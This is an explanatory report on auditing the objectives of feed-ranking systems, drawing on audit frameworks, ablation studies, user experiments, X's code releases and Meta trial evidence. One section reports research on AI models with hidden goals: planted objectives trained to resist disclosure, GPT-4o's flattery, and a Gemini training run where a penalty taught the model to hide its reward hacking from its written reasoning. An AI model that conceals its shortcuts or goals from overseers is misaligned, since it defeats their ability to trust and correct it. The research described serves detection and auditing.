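| Where to look | Evidence | What it rewards | Mismatch with the stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Help pages, letters to investors | Good conversation | – |
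| Value model | Configuration file | Comments of any kind | An insult counts as much as a kind word |
| Launch criterion | Past launch decisions | Weekly visits | Nobody measures the quality of conversation |
| Team targets | Quarterly goals, bonus rules | A 2% rise in visits | Teams gain nothing from better conversation |

A term with a large weight does not always have a large influence on the order of posts, because its influence also depends on how much its prediction differs between them. At X, a share by copied link has a weight of 20 and a like has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the predicted chance of a like typically differs by 0.10 from one post to the next, and the chance of a copied link by 0.001. The like then changes the score by 0.05 and the copied link by only 0.02. An auditor should therefore record each term's weight and how much the term typically changes the score between posts.

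Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, turned this kind of comparison into a full procedure. Most of them worked at Google. Their audit takes place before launch, and its standard is the company's own declared principles. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could affect, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
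2. Mapping: they list who built which part, interview those people, and start a register of ways the system could fail.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the records of data, models and design decisions, using a checklist. If records are missing, they can make the product team write them.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and file everything in a history of the design. They may also recommend cancelling the project.

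The interviews are the most useful part for finding an objective. Raji and colleagues want auditors to note what the metrics leave out and which values they assume. For example, a team that would rather raise false alarms than miss real cases has made a choice about values, even if the records show only a threshold. The interviews can also show how decisions combine. Drawing on safety engineering, Raji and colleagues warn that decisions that are each right in their own context may still contribute to a failure when they interact.

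The paper's two worked examples are invented. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that it may work badly for people who smile differently, including some autistic people, and suggests training the model on more varied faces. The other is a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where the audit might stop the project. These examples show what the paperwork looks like, but not whether the procedure would catch a problem that a real company had missed.

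Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. They also leave open which systems a company should audit and how good a result has to be. They describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", so no one could audit Google Search this way before each of its 13 daily launches. A company could instead audit the whole system periodically, but it would then need a reliable record of the changes between audits.

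Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues designed such a record in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report states what a system optimises and why, and the company keeps updating it for as long as the system runs. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions involved, the technical implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), proposed the reports as a tool for both designers and regulators.

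Two features of the report directly concern the system's objective. First, it separates performance metrics, which the system optimises or its designers use to tune it, from oversight metrics, which the company watches but keeps out of the reward. The company has to explain why each oversight metric matters and why the system doesn't optimise it. Second, the report has a changelog and a list of events that require an update, such as a metric crossing a set limit.

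Facebook could have kept such a record for "meaningful social interactions". The first entry, in January 2018, would have listed the points for likes and comments as performance metrics, and could have named the tone of comments as an oversight metric. The November memo on negative comments would then have triggered an update, and later entries would have explained why Facebook cut the angry reaction from 5 points to zero. The record would not have forced Facebook to change its ranking, but someone would have had to write down why the company left it unchanged.

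With help from Meta's staff, Gilbert and colleagues completed a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve through user feedback. The work raised questions such as whether longer conversations counted as success, which outputs would make Meta take the bot offline, and who could veto its operation. These questions are useful for any chatbot.

Neither procedure seems to have become common practice. Companies may use them privately, but published examples from commercial products are hard to find. Later proposals try to make audits keep up with development. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) adapts a standard procedure for auditing information systems and argues that audits of machine learning should be continuous. *AuditMAI* (2024) would collect much of the evidence automatically while the system runs. Both would produce more complete records, but these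 would show only the choices people made and wrote down, and someone would have to change those choices to learn their effects.

### Removing one part and measuring what moves

Engineers can remove a term from the value model, or change its weight, and compare the results. They can do this offline by re-ranking the posts from yesterday's requests without the term. This is quick and doesn't affect users. It shows which posts would rise or fall, but the company needs an A/B test to learn how people would respond. Facebook did something similar when it cut the boost for reshare chains on civic and health posts. False content declined, which linked the harm to a particular term in the formula.

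Removing one term at a time can mislead when terms overlap. Suppose a quarrelsome post gets 0.10 points for predicted comments, 0.10 for predicted reshares and 0.02 for predicted likes, a total of 0.22. A family photo gets 0.10, all for predicted likes. The post still outranks the photo if either comments or reshares are removed, and falls below it only when both are.

| Terms removed | Quarrelsome post | Family photo | Shown first |
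|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.10 | Quarrel |
| Comments | 0.12 | 0.10 | Quarrel |
| Reshares | 0.12 | 0.10 | Quarrel |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.10 | Photo |

Either term alone is enough to put the quarrel first, so an engineer who tested each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible.

In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) examine the same problem at an earlier stage, where several retrieval routes nominate candidates for ranking. They rebuilt such a system with nine routes and ran it on real users' film ratings. Each route nominates up to 200 films, a fusion step merges the lists and keeps 200 candidates, and a ranking model selects the top ten to show the user.

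For one user, *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th, too low to appear. Seven routes had nominated it, but an eighth, SimpleX-I2I, had not. Switching off SimpleX-I2I alone made no difference to the outcome, and switching off three other routes also left the film out. Switching off all four raised it to sixth place. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting other films, and with the three other routes off, those films displaced *Mary Poppins* from the 200 candidates.

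Li and colleagues call a part of the system responsible if changing it would alter the outcome, either alone or after changes to other parts that don't alter it themselves. The degree of responsibility depends on the smallest number of other changes needed:

responsibility = 1/(1 + number of other changes)

A part that makes the difference alone scores 1. SimpleX-I2I needed three other changes, so it scores 1/4.

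Before the audit starts, the reviewers specify the disputed recommendation, the parts of the system they will examine, who owns each part, and the one change the reviewers may make to each. They also specify which later stages to run again, because switching off a route changes the list that the fusion step and the ranking model receive. Their old results were based on the original list, so reusing them would misrepresent how the changed system behaves.

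Li and colleagues applied the method to 258,809 cases from the film data and two sets of shopping data. Switching off one part at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible parts, depending on the data and the design of the system. But the definition of responsibility is broad. It includes routes that would matter only after engineers had switched off several others, which may never happen. The result shows that single removals are a poor way to tell whether a part played any role in one recommendation, but not that they miss more than 90% of what shapes a feed.

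The method also takes a lot of computation. Nine routes that can each be on or off give 512 combinations to run for every request, and 30 would give over a billion. Trying 128 randomly chosen combinations for each part found 71% to 94% of what the full search found, but with nine routes, 128 is already half of the combinations relevant to a given part.

FunnelAudit has so far covered only retrieval routes and a rule that divides places among them, and only in rebuilt systems. It has not covered ranking weights. It also explains one recommendation at a time, so a company that wanted to learn about its system's objective would have to run it on thousands of posts of some kind, such as quarrelsome ones, and count which parts of the system were responsible most often.

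Live tests have a different weakness. If a company removes the comment term for 1% of users, authors will go on writing for the other 99%, so the test can't show how they would change their posts if it were removed for everyone. Facebook's tests on users had the same weakness when political parties adapted their posts to its new ranking.

### Comparing the metric with what it stands for

Removing the comment term might lower visits but raise satisfaction, and the company would have to decide which measure to rely on. It therefore needs to know how well its proxy metric represents the outcome it cares about. Past experiments can help if the company measured both the proxy and the outcome. For example, an analyst can check whether changes that raised early watching time also raised retention months later or improved survey answers.

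*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) combines three such checks into one score. The first term below uses the correlation between a change's effect on the proxy and its effect on the later outcome. Agreement is the share of experiments in which the proxy and the later outcome moved in the same direction. Fragility is the share of user segments, such as light or heavy users, in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction to the later outcome across all users.

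reliability = 0.6 × (1 + correlation)/2 + 0.2 × agreement + 0.2 × (1 − fragility)

Amudala chose the weights by judgement and tested the score on public data, using 50 simulated experiments in advertising and 30 in video recommendation.

| Data | Correlation | Agreement | Fragility | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 0.42 | 100% | 13% | 0.80 |
| Video | 0.22 | 97% | 68% | 0.62 |

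On average, launch decisions based on these proxies matched those based on the later outcome 98.4% of the time. However, all 80 changes would have been launched based on the proxies, and 79 based on the later outcome, so a company that launched everything without looking at any metric would have done equally well. The data contained almost no bad changes, so they can't show whether the proxies would have caught one.

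The difference in fragility suggests that an early measure can be right about video users as a whole but indicate the wrong direction for most groups of them. Some of the difference may be noise, because small groups give unreliable estimates and Amudala did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

The definition of fragility also leaves out an important kind of harm, because it compares a segment's proxy with the outcome for all users rather than the outcome for that segment. Suppose a change has the following effects.

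| Users | Share of users | Watching time | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80% | +2% | +1% |
| Heavy | 20% | +3% | −2% |
| All | 100% | +2.2% | +0.4% |

PROXIMA reports no fragility because watching time rises in both segments and retention rises overall. Yet heavy users are leaving, even though their watching time rose. Amudala deliberately compares each segment's proxy with the overall outcome, because a company makes one launch decision for everyone. That is reasonable for predicting the decision, but to find out whom it hurts, an audit should compare each segment's proxy with the same segment's later outcome.

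PROXIMA used later behaviour as its standard, and a company that did the same might learn only that its short-run engagement metric predicts long-run engagement. Surveys come closer to measuring long-term user value, but they need many answers. The earlier estimate of 19,000 answers to detect a one-point change in satisfaction applies to each segment separately, so ten segments would need 190,000. Combining many past experiments reduces the number needed, because the analyst wants to know whether the metric and the survey usually agree, not the effect of each change. The company also has to repeat the check, since the agreement may weaken once teams start trying to raise the metric.

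### Replaying past launch decisions

A company with a good metric can still launch bad changes if its rule for using the metric is poor. A rule might require a statistically significant gain, or accept any gain that doesn't worsen a guardrail metric. Chou and colleagues compare such rules using a company's past experiments. For each rule, they identify which version it would have launched in every experiment, then add up those versions' effects on the company's "north star", the long-run outcome it most wants to improve.

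They used this method on 123 tests at Netflix to compare the existing rule with two alternatives. Under the existing rule, Netflix launched the version with the largest significant gain on an established proxy metric. One alternative was to do the same with a new proxy. The other was to launch the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, provided either proxy showed a significant gain. This last rule would have increased the total improvement in the north star metric by an estimated 33%, and Netflix adopted it. The evidence was only suggestive, because chance would produce a difference this large 7% to 9% of the time if the rules were equally good.

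The difficult part is estimating the totals fairly, because of the winner's curse. The size of that bias differs between metrics, so it can change which rule looks best. The remedy is the split described earlier, in which analysts choose the winner with some of a test's users and measure its effect on the rest. In the model that Chou and colleagues use, the estimated yield of a rule, apart from a scaling factor, is:

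same users: shared true effects + shared luck

split users: shared true effects

"Shared true effects" measures how far changes that really raise the proxy also raise the north star. "Shared luck" measures how far chance moves both together, for example, when a test group happens to contain more enthusiastic users.

Suppose a company is choosing between clicks and completed videos as its proxy, and the scaling factor is the same for both. With invented numbers:

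| Proxy | Shared true effects | Shared luck | Estimate from the same users | Estimate from split users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Completed videos | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The uncorrected estimate favours clicks, even though changes that raise clicks do little for retention. In Netflix's uncorrected totals, the either-proxy rule looked far better than the rule that used the new proxy alone, but after splitting, the two looked about equally good. Analysts could also improve the comparison between a proxy and a survey by measuring the effect on the proxy in one half of the users and the survey answers in the other.

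Netflix wanted to raise a business outcome, but a company could use the same calculation to audit its objective. It would replace the north star with user satisfaction and estimate how much satisfaction the existing rule had lost compared with a rule that had a guardrail. This requires past tests that measured satisfaction. The method also assumes that each change has the same effect regardless of which others the company launched. Chou and colleagues consider that a fair approximation for many modest changes in different parts of a product, but it means the method can't detect harm that arises from combinations of changes.

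Auditors should also check whether managers followed the official launch rule. Suppose a company has tested 50 changes that raised visits and lowered satisfaction, and 50 that did the opposite. If it launched 40 of the first group and only 5 of the second, it put visits first, regardless of its launch policy. Some decisions will have had other reasons, such as cost, so the pattern across many launches is better evidence than any one of them. Reviewing past decisions can't establish whether the company chose the right north star metric.

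### Looking for goals that nobody chose

People set each weight and launch rule, so an auditor can find them in a file or infer them from decisions. Training can also give a model a goal that nobody chose, as when GPT-4o learned to flatter. Methods for finding such goals are hard to evaluate on real models because no one knows for certain what goals those models have. Researchers have therefore planted goals in models and tested whether others could find them.

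In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the reward signals in its training would score highly, including things those signals scored highly by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This result is what one would expect if the extra access helped, but four teams are too few to show how much it helped.

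One technique from this work has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Models trained to conceal something are usually trained to do so in their replies, so they may reveal it when writing as the user. A company could test its feed's auditors in a similar way, by secretly raising one weight in a copy of the ranking system and seeing whether they notice.

A test with a single planted objective shows little about auditing in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), many of them also at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, built 56 models to test auditing more broadly. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and further training made the models much less likely to admit to it. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model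 at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied openings of texts for the model under test to continue. Tools that examined a model's internal calculations helped less, and one meant to push models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the agent used the tool too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

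Success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in up to 86.6% of attempts when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but it helped much less when the model had learned from examples. Neither kind of training closely resembles the way a chatbot picks up flattery from users' ratings, so nobody knows which result better predicts success in real cases.

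The agent reliably found conspicuous behaviour (flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond) just by talking to the models, which suggests that a similar check might have caught the GPT-4o update before its release. A clean result is weaker evidence about rarer behaviour. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their method finds such goals 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, there is still about a 4.5% chance that the model has one. A stronger auditing agent than Haiku 4.5 would presumably do better, though stronger models might also hide more.

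Anthropic used automated auditing agents when it tested Claude Opus 4 before release, according to *ANCHOR* (2026). *ANCHOR* extends the approach to AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, with an auditor that plays a malicious user.

A company can also look for unintended goals by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but training can spoil this evidence. In October 2026 Google described an example, a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) also applied to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) announced the findings in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

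During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who searched the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks increased in proportion to those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46.

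This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This supports the view that the penalty had trained the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts rather than to stop taking them.

Auditors can't judge a model's reasoning without knowing how the company trained the model. A Reward Report could record which text each reward and penalty applied to. Auditors should also compare the reasoning with the finished work, where the shortcuts remained visible in Google's run.

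## What can outsiders learn about a system's goal?

Researchers, journalists and users outside the company usually see only what the system shows them, unless a lawsuit reveals internal documents or the law gives them access to data. They have to infer the system's goal from its output, and very different goals can produce the same output.

### What one ordering reveals

In the earlier example, post B outranked post A once a comment was worth more than three likes. Let a like count 1 and a comment count w. A feed that shows A above B then tells an outsider only that

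0.10 + 0.01w > 0.04 + 0.03w

so w is less than 3, and a w of 0 fits the ordering as well as 2.9. Another pair may give a lower limit. Suppose post C, with a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment, appears above post D, with 0.09 and 0.01. Then w must be greater than 2. Every further pair adds an inequality, and someone with enough well-chosen pairs could work out w quite precisely.

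Outsiders can't do this because they don't see the predicted probabilities. If the platform's model gave B a 0.02 chance of a comment instead of 0.03, A's place above B would show only that w is less than 6. Public counts of likes and comments are a poor substitute because they cover everyone who saw a post, while the value model uses predictions for one viewer.

Even with the probabilities, outsiders may not be able to work out the goal if those probabilities rise and fall together. Suppose a long view is always ten times as likely as a comment. A platform that gives 5 points for a comment and none for a long view will then order posts exactly like one that gives 1 point for a comment and 0.4 for a long view. The first platform rewards only comments and the second gets four fifths of its score from viewing, but outsiders could not tell them apart with any amount of feed data. In its notes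 on a May 2026 code release, X (2026) lists 15 actions that its model predicts, and many of these probably overlap.

Other parts of the system also affect the order of posts. Antipov reports that in August 2026, X lowered the scores of posts by authors who had already appeared in the feed, rearranged posts so that adjacent ones were less alike, and lifted some posts by little-known authors to around 15th or 16th place. An outsider who inferred the weights from such a post's position would be misled. X also dropped posts older than 48 hours before ranking, so an older post's absence is not evidence that it scored low.

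The feed also depends on what other people posted that day and on what the user did before. Someone who watches only cooking videos may get a feed full of recipes whether the system maximises clicks, watch time or satisfaction. To learn more, outsiders have to create situations in which these goals would lead to different feeds.

### Test accounts

Outsiders can investigate a system's goal with automated test accounts, which are programs that use a product according to a script. The researcher chooses each account's age, location and behaviour, and so knows its full history.

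In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran dozens of such accounts on TikTok. Each was assigned interests, which it never entered in the app and showed only by lingering on or rewatching matching videos. One account lingered on videos about sadness and depression. After about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were on those subjects. TikTok objected that the accounts did not behave like real people, who have more varied interests.

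A later Finnish replication found no such "rabbit hole". The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a test account measures how one version of a system, in one country, reacts to one script. TikTok changes its ranking, and the supply of gloomy videos may differ between languages. The script also matters, because an account that watches every sad video and skips everything else gives the system less basis for recommending other topics than one that sometimes finishes a football clip. A striking result from a single test account is therefore weak evidence about what usually happens to users.

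The Journal's test showed that TikTok could respond quickly to watching time alone, but not what goal those responses served. A system that maximised watching time would have shown this account sad videos, but so would a system designed to please its users, because the account behaved exactly like someone who wanted them. To distinguish the two goals, an account has to send conflicting signals, for example by watching a video to the end and then pressing "not interested". Test accounts alone also can't measure how far a feed departs from what people want, because there is no person behind them to say whether they were glad to have seen the videos.

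### Changing one thing about a user

Counterfactual metrics apply this idea by measuring how a system's recommendations would change if a user's data were different in one respect and the same in all others. Two real users differ in many respects at once, so an auditor can instead compare groups of accounts that are identical except for one or two behaviours. A test of sad videos might look like this (the numbers are invented).

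| Watches sad videos to the end | Presses "not interested" on them | Sad videos in the later feed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 2% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% |

Watching raises the share by 35 percentage points, from 5% to 40%. Among accounts that watch, pressing the button lowers it by 10 points, so an explicit refusal undoes less than a third of the effect of watching. These results are much more informative than the single account, because a system that put users' stated wishes first would show a different pattern.

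It still doesn't measure the weights directly. On X, pressing "not interested" affects later scores through the model's estimate of how likely this viewer is to press the button again. If the response is weak, the company may have chosen to give the button little weight, or its model may have learned little from a button few people use. The user sees the same feed whether the cause is that choice about goals or the technical failing.

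A related metric, reachability, measures whether a user could get a certain kind of item recommended through any realistic change in behaviour. For example, someone who has watched sad videos for months might want to know whether watching something else for two weeks would be enough to get different recommendations. If not, the system keeps basing recommendations on people's past behaviour, whatever it optimises. Auditors can also change other people's data but not the user's, to find out how much strangers influence what the user sees.

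A company can calculate such metrics by running the same request twice with different histories. Outsiders have to compare pairs of accounts on a live product, and chance differences between them can look like an effect. Antipov notes that some of X's settings depend on a user's experimental group, so two identical accounts may get different versions of the ranking. An auditor needs many accounts in each row of the table to average out these differences.

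### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Outsiders can ask users whether they want what a system gives them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* to compare Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed, without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 active Twitter users in the United States, who took part 1,730 times in total.

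Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and hid the page while collecting them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether it was political, how it made them feel about each political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Since the same person rated both sets, differences between people could not explain the results.

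The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking relative to the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
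| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among the political tweets Twitter selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Readers also felt slightly happier with Twitter's selection (+0.12), so the ranking raised emotion in general, but anger the most. The ranking also showed readers more opposing views, raising the share of political tweets from the other side from 11% to 16%. The share from the reader's own side rose less, from 48% to 50%.

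The last two rows are the most useful for auditing a system's objective. Twitter's ranking greatly increased the time people spent on the service, as earlier research had found, but participants barely preferred its selection overall and liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. A system that aimed mainly at what people say they want seems unlikely to do worse on politics than chronological order. The result doesn't identify the goal Twitter had instead, because ranking by replies, time spent or return visits might each have produced it.

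Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's selection, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that followed stated preferences might therefore be calmer but more one-sided. Favouring the less hostile tweets when people wanted several equally greatly reduced the divisive content without satisfying people less, and avoided the one-sidedness. This part of the study was exploratory, and Twitter had selected about half of the tweets available for the third feed.

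The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the study covered only the top of the feed. It also compared the ranked and chronological feeds on a platform where people already wrote for the ranked one. If they had learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm ranked those tweets higher, the chronological feed would have contained them too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's effect.

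### Reordering real feeds

Milli and colleagues compared selections of tweets but did not change what people saw in daily use. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed real feeds from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. Its browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items that Facebook, Reddit or X sent to a user's computer, and rearranged, removed or added items before the user saw them.

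The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. The first ranked posts higher if they showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The second did the same and also ranked posts lower if they contained insults or outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

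Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between political sides by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This effect is small, and the researchers tested ten outcomes. If the alternatives had changed none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. But an earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points, so the finding is less likely to be due to chance.

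Outsiders can learn more about the platforms' goals from the effects on use. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If a platform's ranking already maximised time spent, people should spend less time there when somebody else rearranges it, as they did on Facebook and Reddit. Use of X rose, so its own ranking apparently did not maximise the time these users spent on its website. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume platforms have already found the best compromise between profit and the good of society.

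X's result has several possible explanations. X may have been aiming for something other than time, such as replies, or aiming for time and doing it badly. Users may also have needed longer to find what they came for, as in the Bing experiment, where worse search results at first led to more searching. The study offers some support for this: people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Finally, the extension worked only on computers, and X could have tuned its ranking for phones, where most people use social media, without maximising the time desktop users spent.

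Although 17,095 people installed the extension, the researchers analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. The last survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout distorted the comparison between groups, but people who keep such an extension for months may differ from other users.

In a second experiment, William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues took the opposite approach and wrote the ranking themselves, using the social network Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which appeared in Nature. Over eight weeks around the same election, 2,000 Bluesky users received a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement, or a "diversified" feed. The diversified feed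 limited the reach of people who post very often and made toxic posts less likely to appear.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other side than people with the chronological feed did, but they did not post, like or share differently. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

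The researchers chose the engagement feed's goal, so their experiment shows what kind of content that goal tends to produce, at least on a left-leaning network during an election. It shows nothing directly about the goals of X or Meta, whose systems have many other terms and filters, but it can make observations of those systems more informative. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a platform ranks mainly by engagement or mainly by something else. If engagement feeds amplify outrage 90% of the time and other feeds do so 45% of the time (invented figures), then seeing outrage amplified raises the probability that the platform ranks mainly by engagement from 50% to 67%, which leaves a one-in-three chance that it ranks mainly by something else.

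Like a company's own live tests, neither experiment shows how authors would adapt if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. That adaptation could make the effects larger. Earlier tests that Meta ran with academics, such as chronological feeds and the removal of reshares, found no effect on polarization. Those tests have the same limitation, so they don't show that the default ranking was harmless.

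### What X and Twitter published

If a company published its whole ranking system, outsiders would no longer have to infer the weights. Among large social networks, Twitter (now X) has come closest to doing this, in several releases that each left out different parts.

The first release, in March 2023, included a file with the weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the weight of a predicted report as roughly −369. The release came about a month after Milli and colleagues had finished collecting data, and the weights suggest an explanation for their results. If angry political tweets attract replies, a system with these weights will favour them even if readers don't want them. The experiment did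 not vary the weights, so this explanation is likely but not demonstrated.

In January 2026 X published new code but withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X also left out the trained model and its training data. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that readers could tell that a block counted against a post but not by how much. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases create only a pretence that outsiders can audit the system.

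The May 2026 release added a pre-trained model so that anyone could run the whole process from retrieval to ranking. But it was only a small version of the full model, and X's notes gave the formula without numbers. In August X published the weights and the code that trains the full model, along with synthetic data for trying out the code.

| Release | Weights | Trained model | Real training data |
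|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| January 2026 | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | No | Miniature only | No |
| August 2026 | Yes | No | No |

Outsiders learned some things from the August code that they could hardly have learned from feeds. For instance, when X labels a post as probable spam, it stops recommending the post to strangers, though the author's followers may still see it. The author would notice only that new readers had stopped coming. X also counts a report in its ranking only if the person reporting the post saw it in their home feed, so a group that shares a link to a post and reports it together should have little effect.

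In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X described the release as the code that affects a post's visibility in its main feed. However, an anonymous guide to the code, *What's missing* (2026), lists several omissions, including the model's trained parameters, the advertising auction and the instructions for the language model that labels posts. Some cut-off values had been replaced with 9.99.

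The model's unpublished parameters matter most for understanding the objective. The published weights give a predicted reply 5 points, but calculating the probability of a reply to a particular post requires the trained model. If the model overestimated replies to angry posts, the feed would favour those posts, and outsiders couldn't tell from the published weights. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system and that the model does "all the heavy lifting", so more of the ranking now depends on the part it hasn't published. Researchers could use the August code to train their own model, but training on different data would produce a different model from X's.

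X has reasons to hold some of this back. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment by a German media research institute, calls the missing data sensitive and its absence unsurprising. Training data records what individual people read, liked and reported. Published weights can also help people manipulate the ranking. In November 2026 X introduced labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. According to X's description, quoted by Mick, predicted replies to a post with the reply label no longer count towards its rank. Some users presumably wrote posts to attract replies long before August, but published weights make this easier.

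Mick could not confirm that this penalty was already in force in early December, because the switch that activates it is not in the public code. Nor can outsiders tell from the published files whether X's servers run any of the released code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Elon Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matches it. Without such a check, test accounts can provide partial evidence. If those accounts' feeds still favour posts written to attract replies after X has announced a penalty, either the penalty is off or something else outweighs it.

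Launch criteria are the largest gap. They are absent from X's May notes, Antipov's account of the August release, and the list in *What's missing*. The history of one weight shows why they matter. According to Mick, X reached its December weight for "not interested" in four steps from August. The first two each made the weight exactly 10% larger, which looks like engineers adjusting it gradually. The engineers may have kept each step because users complained less, stayed longer, or came back more often, and the public code would be the same in every case.

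## What did court evidence show about Meta's goals?

Companies rarely publish their launch criteria or team targets, but a lawsuit can force them to hand over documents that describe both. This happens in discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side obtains evidence from the other and lawyers question executives under oath. In 2026, juries in three trials saw such evidence about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley sued Meta and Google, claiming that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. New Mexico accused Meta of failing to disclose what it knew about addiction and child sexual exploitation on its platforms. California and three other states, whose case was tried in Oakland, accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children.

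To argue that Meta had designed its products to be addictive, the plaintiffs' lawyers had to show what its staff were trying to achieve. The trials therefore partly served as an audit of the products' objectives, although none of these courts was asked what the products optimise.

### The exhibits on time spent

Four documents deal most directly with the time people spend on Meta's products.

| Year | Document |
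|---|---|
| 2015 | An email whose author hoped for 12% more time spent |
| 2017 | Goals for the time teenagers spend |
| 2022 | "Milestones" for Instagram, with average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026 |
| 2022 | The performance review of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram |

The milestones amount to two more minutes per day each year, or 15% over three years. *Takeaways*, a CNN report from the Los Angeles courtroom by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, quotes Mosseri as writing that Reels, Instagram's short videos, had "driven time to all-time highs". He added that a personal "stretch goal" was to put Instagram on course to overtake TikTok on time spent.

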